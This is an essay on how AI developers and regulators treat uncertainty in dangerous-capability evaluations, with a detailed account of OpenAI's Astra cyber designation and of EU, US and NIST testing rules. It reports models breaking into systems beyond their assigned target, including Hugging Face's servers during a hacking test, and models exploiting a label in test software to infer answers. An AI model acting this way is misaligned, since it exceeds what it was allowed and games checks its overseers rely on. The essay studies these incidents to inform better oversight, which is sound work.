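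Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The agent performed about as well on the company's dangerous-capability tests as the earlier o3 model, which OpenAI had not treated as High. This suggests that OpenAI's handling of doubt had changed more than the measured capability had. In August, OpenAI explained its High designation of gpt-5-thinking in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent.

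Google uses alerts that are supposed to go off before a model reaches a danger threshold. Gemini 3 Pro triggered the alert for hacking, but Google cleared the model after it failed a newer and harder set of challenges. An alert resembles a guard band because it covers a range of results just below the limit. But a guard band that resolved doubt against the developer would have led to safeguards, whereas Google relied on a second, small test.

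### Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and expert opinions. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training.

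Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but it may have learned about some of them in training. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore ran a further test, which it built from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well on it and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

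In longer trials, OpenAI's experts let Astra work alone on widely used software. After 29 hours, it broke into a version of a browser that lacked some of the public release's protections. Adapting the attack to the public release took another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model meets the Critical threshold.

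Even this evidence falls slightly short of the definition, which requires success against "many" hardened systems, because OpenAI describes only two. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A developer that insisted on proof could have kept disputing the designation for some time.

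OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes precautions including a two-week pause in some training, a longer hold on its largest planned training run, and new monitoring that adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. Not all of these precautions were due to doubts about Astra. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to an earlier incident in which other models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. The large training run restarted on August 28, and OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

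OpenAI's biology designation has remained precautionary for much longer. In September 2026, 14 months after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still said it was treating its models as High in biology as a precaution, although by its own count Astra exceeded three of the four test thresholds. It said wet-lab studies, in which people do real laboratory work with a model's help, might still change the conclusion. It also treats GPT-6 Sol and Luna, two cheaper models, as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

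In a doubtful case in 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below the CB-2 weapons threshold instead of giving it a precautionary designation.

### Which way do the frameworks count doubt?

The policy Anthropic applied to Opus 4 required stricter protections if models reached its thresholds, or "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them". This is a reversed rule, because the burden is on the developer, and it has a guard band, because a model only slightly below a threshold also gets the protections. Google's policy also puts the burden on the developer, but it has no comparable requirement that the model be far below the threshold.

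OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the company more discretion. Whether a model has reached a threshold depends on test results and on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the automated tests stay below their thresholds, the company's Safety Advisory Group "may conclude" that the model lacks the capability, with no further testing. OpenAI does promise to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. But these passages don't oblige it to treat a model as having reached a threshold whenever doubt remains, so it could go back to demanding proof without changing the framework.

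Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centers on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and covers the old safety levels in an appendix. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the rewrite, argues that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. It also says that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, but acknowledges that the company had given people the impression that it was bound to pause development, alone if necessary.

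In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, welcomed the added transparency and said that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. But it noted that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI also had not made an expected update to its framework by the time Astra came under suspicion. The 2025 version says that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, and that the company should "halt further development" of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from that time, noted that those safeguards were still unspecified. On August 18, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting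 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a revision was under way.

OpenAI stopped some work on Astra and continued other work under stricter controls. Its compliance with the rule depends on whether the new controls met the Critical standard. OpenAI had to define that standard while already developing a model that might require it.

### What incentive remains?

The reversed rule works well against small samples but not against weak elicitation. The developer also controls the decisions that follow the test. At OpenAI, the company's own leaders make up the Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to senior management. Management decides, and a board committee provides oversight. The same process determined that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. If a developer can choose the safeguards and judge whether they suffice, a dangerous result restricts it less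 than the word "Critical" suggests.

How a developer treats doubt can also depend on the consequences of a designation. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology partly because it can't exclude that level, but it doesn't treat Astra as Critical, because the model scored below all four thresholds for that level. These scores are a good reason to treat the two levels differently. On a test of predicting which animals a coronavirus could infect, for example, Astra's best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. But OpenAI also already had safeguards for High biology, while a Critical designation could have stopped development.

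Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 followed the same pattern. The company took the ASL-3 precautions it had prepared and ruled out the need for ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but its May 2025 policy contained no public definition. Without one, outsiders had little basis for checking what Anthropic had ruled out. A spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 promise.

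Astra's cybersecurity designation is the best evidence against the suspicion that developers take precautions only when they sacrifice little by doing so. OpenAI announced its doubts before it had finished testing and accepted delays to its most important model.

Developers can also change the tests. For Critical biology, OpenAI retired two of its three earlier tests and added three new ones, with preliminary thresholds. It had a good reason to drop at least one, because some versions of the model had worked out from a label in the test software that each question had exactly one right answer. OpenAI says it was working on the replacements before it began testing Astra. Modest changes to the thresholds would not have affected most of the results, but the score on virus shells was 0.53, which was below OpenAI's threshold of 0.60 and would have exceeded a threshold of 0.50.

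A precautionary designation can also remove the reason to keep measuring. OpenAI settled whether Astra was Critical in cybersecurity within 25 days, but it has left the High biology question open since July 2025. This is partly because a computer can check within seconds whether an attack worked, while a laboratory study can take months. The cybersecurity question was also delaying a major release, whereas a firm answer on biology would probably just have confirmed safeguards that were already running.

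OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four High-level biology tests because models may be scoring too close to the top of the scale. Retiring tests that can no longer measure progress makes sense, but losing these two would leave even less evidence about where the threshold lies, unless OpenAI replaces them with harder tests or laboratory studies.

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must confirm that this has happened, conclude that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

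Both companies have begun to give outsiders a larger role. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Someone independent also needs to check any finding that a model doesn't need safeguards.

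### What do unneeded safeguards cost?

Safeguards block some harmless work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99% for the previous model. A researcher who sends 200 such requests a week would see about nine refusals instead of two. But Astra also refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%. In OpenAI's own test, refusals of harmless requests rose less, from 1.1% to 2.2%.

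An unneeded safeguard can do much more harm in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often need the same help. Under its normal safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. It completed 92% for vetted users of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue program. Astra needs safeguards because it has dangerous hacking skills, but mistakenly designating another model as dangerous could deprive legitimate users of about as much help. An access program reduces this loss only for people who qualify and have time to apply.

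These precautions also raise computing costs. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 classifiers to raise them only moderately, while OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the cost of monitoring Astra's use of tools as significant. A developer that takes these precautions may lose customers to one that doesn't.

The case for precaution is that the harm could be enormous. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose the safeguards on one model cost the developer and its users $200 million a year, and a disaster would cost $200 billion. The safeguards are worth having if they reduce the yearly chance of a disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. If there is a 20% chance that the model has crossed the danger threshold, the safeguards would need to reduce the risk from a model that has crossed it by more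 than 0.5 points. Nobody knows the real figures well, but safeguards can make sense before a developer is sure that a model is dangerous.

Adding safeguards as a precaution also gives developers time to find mistakes in them before they are essential. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for protecting Opus 4 with safeguards. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent and recommended it as a model for other developers.

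### When every model gets the label

If a developer applies the designation to each new model as a precaution, outsiders eventually learn very little from it. The next table assumes that half of all models are dangerous, with a true success rate of 65%, and that the rest are harmless, with a rate of 35%. The threshold is again 50%.

| How the developer decides | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models designated | Share of designated models that are dangerous |
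|---|---|---|---|
| Requires proof of danger, 20 tasks | 75% | under 0.1% | over 99% |
| Requires proof of safety, 20 tasks | under 0.1% | 75% | 57% |
| Requires proof of safety, 200 tasks | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| Designates every model | 0% | 100% | 50% |

With 20 tasks, the precautionary label is only slightly more informative than labeling every model without testing it. With 200 tasks, it is almost as reliable as proof and misses almost nothing. Weak tests are therefore the main reason the label loses its meaning.

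If every new model gets the label "High," a government can't tell which one deserves attention first, and customers may come to see the safeguards as a formality. It is also harder to notice if a developer quietly relaxes the safeguards, because nobody knows how much danger they were preventing.

A developer can avoid much of this by stating whether it has shown that a model reached the threshold or has only failed to rule that out. OpenAI did so for Astra's hacking skills when it moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets". OpenAI's biology designation would be more useful if the company also published which result would end the doubt and when it expects to have that result.

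## Which rules set a minimum quality for AI capability tests?

No AI law seems to set a limit like the EU's caps on measurement uncertainty, which are 20% for a nitrogen oxide monitor and 50% for a water laboratory. The closest equivalent is a voluntary EU code whose signatories promise rigorous tests and strong elicitation, but it sets no figure for either. A regulator could fairly easily set a minimum test size, but a developer could meet it and still elicit too little of a model's capability.

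### What developers promise in the EU

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. Before putting such a model on the European market, a developer that has signed the safety chapter assesses at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

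Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a developer's tests must have internal validity (the result is accurate for the test setting), external validity (the result is informative about behavior elsewhere) and reproducibility. The glossary lists "large enough sample sizes" and measuring statistical power only as examples of how to show internal validity. A developer may offer other evidence, and nobody has defined "large enough". The drafters had earlier left out key performance indicators, and in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) they warned that the final version wouldn't contain any either.

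The elicitation requirement is firmer. Developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and give the model the tools it is likely to have in normal use. Testers must also get enough computing power, staff and time. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most tests, one of the few numbers in the chapter.

A developer that decides a risk is acceptable must include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and other uncertainties. The margin works like a guard band that counts doubt against the developer, but the developer chooses its width and must justify it to the European Commission's AI Office.

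Signatories also need independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first covers a developer that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must then count the missing evaluation as added uncertainty. The second covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on any relevant lightweight benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error".

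That last condition could reward a developer for using a small benchmark. Suppose the old model answers 50% of questions correctly and the new one is really 5 points better. With 100 independent questions, the new model scores no higher than the old one about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 questions, this happens about 1% of the time. If the developer could also ignore any difference that isn't statistically significant, the better model would qualify almost 90% of the time with 100 questions and 39% with 1,000. Using 100 questions would allow a margin of 14 points, which is hardly negligible. Samwald and colleagues ask for a wide safety margin here too, but they give no number that would settle whether 14 points is too much.

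### How binding is the Code?

The AI Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and it binds companies whether or not they sign the Code. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance, though following it isn't conclusive proof. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta hasn't signed.

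Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, require safeguards or have a model withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can also commission its own evaluations, with access to source code.

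The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, which it has held with developers since 2025, and to use its formal powers if those aren't enough. It is unclear whether it has used those powers over the quality of a test. A minimum standard could emerge from these private talks if officials keep asking for calculations of statistical power, but outsiders wouldn't necessarily learn what it was.

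The AI Office could also publish one. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Code's chairs asked the Office to keep adding guidance on how to comply.

### What American rules say

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that tests its model on ten tasks can comply if it reports this honestly, but the same test would violate the law if the developer's framework had promised 200 tasks. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise little about the size of their tests.

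New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, which would at least have let someone check their quality. Amendments have since brought the act closer to California's model.

The federal government has a voluntary framework for testing AI models, but as of Wang's 2026 report, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, the administration had not disclosed the document or the testing metrics. President Trump's order of June 2026 invited companies to give security agencies early access to their models, but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finalized the framework on August 3. It covers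 hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026).

The administration later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it refused despite a September agreement. The framework may contain a good minimum standard or none.

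One bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, deals directly with test quality. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy, with red teams whose expertise and resources are comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. This standard resembles the EU's elicitation requirement, and neither sets a numerical minimum.

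### Guidance that could supply a standard

Technical bodies have written more about test quality than legislators have, though their advice is voluntary. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the most detailed document on elicitation and represents the work of institutes from nine countries and the EU. It advises evaluators to use power analysis "where possible" to decide how many tasks they need, and to weigh power against cost. It doesn't cover uplift studies with people, and it leaves problems specific to testing AI agents to other guides, although both kinds of test matter a great deal for dangerous capabilities.

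The Network also warns evaluators not to tune their prompts on the tasks they use for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. That protects against a flattering score, but it leaves only 40 to 60 of 200 tasks for the result that counts. (The Network adds that these shares are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more.)

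*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, announced a draft guide in January 2026 on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmark tests. A month later, NIST published a report on statistical uncertainty, summarized in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The report distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions, which is usually what people want to know.

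The choice greatly affects the stated uncertainty. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on 100 tasks, and that differences between tasks account for 60% of the variance in its results while inconsistency on the same task accounts for the rest. The table gives the 95% margin of error in percentage points.

| Attempts per task | Margin for these 100 tasks | Margin for all similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
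| 1 | ±6.2 | ±9.8 |
| 5 | ±2.8 | ±8.1 |
| 80 | ±0.7 | ±7.6 |

A developer could run the same tasks 80 times and report a margin of less than one point, even though its uncertainty about similar tasks had barely changed. For a dangerous capability, the uncertainty about similar tasks, shown in the right-hand column, is the relevant figure because an attacker won't choose a task from the benchmark.

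NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. NIST tried this method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks and often got narrower intervals. The method relies on more assumptions, so a regulator that accepted it would want the developer to commit to those assumptions before seeing the results.

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers benchmarks and uplift studies, which are trials with people. NIST published a draft on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, in November 2026, and it is open for comment until February 22.

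STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to disclose details such as how they elicited the model, how uncertain the scores are and how well people do on the same test. Like SB 53, it governs disclosure, so a developer could satisfy it by fully reporting a test that is far too small. Even so, a regulator can't enforce a minimum quality unless developers report these details.

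### A worked minimum

Veterinary drug laboratories must use screening tests that detect at least 95% of samples at the legal limit. A similar criterion would suit AI capability tests. It might require a test to have at least a 90% chance of flagging a model whose true success rate is 10 percentage points above the threshold.

The number of tasks this takes depends on the decision rule. The table assumes a threshold of 50% and independent tasks.

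| True rate above the threshold by | Tasks needed if any score above 50% counts | Tasks needed if the whole 95% interval must be above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 160 | about 1,070 |
| 10 points | about 40 | about 270 |
| 15 points | about 17 | about 120 |

Halving the distance roughly quadruples the number of tasks. A regulator would have to choose the distance by deciding how much excess capability a test may miss, which is a judgment about harm. A developer that acts only on proof of danger would need almost seven times as many tasks as one that acts on the score alone.

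The table shows the chance that each of OpenAI's four tests for High capability in biology would flag a model 10 points above the test's threshold, assuming the questions are independent. This gives an idea of how current practice would fare.

| Test | Questions | If the score must exceed the threshold | If the whole interval must exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | over 99.9% | 96% |
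| Published protocols | 108 | 98% | 55% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 99% | 44% |
| Unpublished protocols | 156 | 99% | 68% |

OpenAI compares the scores themselves with the thresholds, so all four tests would meet the 90% criterion. If OpenAI required proof of danger, only the largest test would meet the criterion. A leading developer can therefore meet a minimum of this kind, at least for question-and-answer tests.

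The criterion would have to count independent tasks, or developers could satisfy it with near-duplicates. According to the subtitle of *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), more tasks won't always fix a ranking of AI agents. If a test asks three questions about each protocol, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, it needs 540 questions about 180 protocols to be as precise as a test with 270 independent tasks.

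Trials with people would be harder to bring up to standard. A trial needs about 85 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation. OpenAI's 2024 study had 25, and the Anthropic trial described earlier had 8 to 10. A regulator might have to accept a larger distance for these trials or pool several studies.

If the developer has to prove safety instead, as the safety margin in the EU Code suggests, a small test rarely clears a dangerous model. A minimum test quality is still useful under that rule because it keeps precautionary labels informative.

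### What the number leaves out

Extra tasks don't correct for weak elicitation, so a regulator could add a minimum elicitation protocol. It might require the developer to test a version of the model without refusal training, allow several attempts at each task, and keep raising the token budget until the score stops improving. The score may still be rising when the money runs out, as the UK's AI Security Institute found with hacking challenges. In that case, the developer would have to treat the score as a lower bound and couldn't use it to clear the model.

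The test budget should bear some relation to a real attacker's resources. The EU Code's provisions on protecting models from theft define a non-state attacker as a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A regulator could use that figure for capability tests as well. At $50 per million tokens, $1 million buys 20 billion tokens, or 400 times the largest budget per attempt in the institute's hacking tests. No developer would spend that much on every task, but it could do so on a few realistic attacks.

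Like a prescribed laboratory method, a fixed protocol goes out of date, because prompting techniques and agent tools change within months. The EU's requirement to match likely attackers stays current longer, but outsiders find it difficult to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the requirement with what eight companies reported, such as Anthropic's flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests. A list of such techniques doesn't show how much capability the company missed.

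Outside testers can roughly estimate how far a developer's test understates a model's capability. Suppose a developer can clear a model only if the upper end of the score's confidence interval is below 50%. The developer's test gives a score of 42% on 270 tasks, with an interval that ends at about 48%, so the developer would clear the model. An outside team then spends a month improving the tools and reaches 49% on the same tasks, with an interval that ends at about 55%. If the higher score counts, the developer can't clear the model. The 7-point gap is also evidence of how wide the safety margin should be next time, much as comparisons between laboratories reveal errors that a single laboratory can't detect.

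This works only if the outside team has enough access and a reason to try hard. External evaluators often get little time and a limited version of the model. A firm that gets most of its income from one developer is in the same position as a chimney-testing contractor, and its low scores are hard to interpret. Under the Code, evaluators can't depend financially on the developer, but the developer still picks them. A regulator could assign the team, or pay it a bonus for beating the developer's score on tasks that neither side has seen.

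### Cost, secrecy and tests that age

Developers can object that a numerical minimum would be too expensive. At $2,000 per task, the figure used earlier, 270 tasks cost $540,000 for one capability. If those were only the 20% to 30% set aside for the final score, the full set would have 900 to 1,350 tasks and cost $1.8 million to $2.7 million, a serious burden for a small company. But the Code's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow the safety chapter, and a developer can use the same tasks for several models.

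Better statistical methods can make the tests cheaper to run. With five attempts per task, the method in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) closely tracks estimates based on 80 attempts. This saves most of the computing cost but doesn't reduce the number of different tasks needed. The International Network has left open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

A stronger objection is that published tasks can end up in training data, which makes later scores meaningless, and that tasks about weapons may help people who would misuse them. However, a developer can publish the number of tasks, the power calculation and the token budget without revealing any questions. Under the Code, the AI Office already gets the full results with at least five random samples from each relevant test, while the public gets a summary.

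A government can also withhold test tasks from the developer. In July 2026, NIST started a program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The first tests are of models that handle images and text, and they don't cover dangerous capabilities. In October, the company Scale published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it made with the US government's AI testing center. The benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

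The objection about aging holds for rules that name specific tests. If a law had required a particular biology benchmark in 2024, developers might now have to run a test on which every leading model scores almost perfectly. NIST seems to be moving away from uniform tests altogether. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft that helps organizations design their own evaluations.

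A rule that requires a certain statistical power at a stated distance from the threshold doesn't name a test, so the developer can replace old tasks without waiting for a new law. Keeping an old test is also fairly safe if the developer has to prove safety, because a model that gets nearly everything right can't be cleared. Replacing the test is riskier, because a developer that writes harder tasks also resets the threshold and could set it just above what its next model can do. A regulator would have to require developers to fix the new threshold before testing that model, and to run an older model on both sets of tasks so that others can see how much harder the new ones are.
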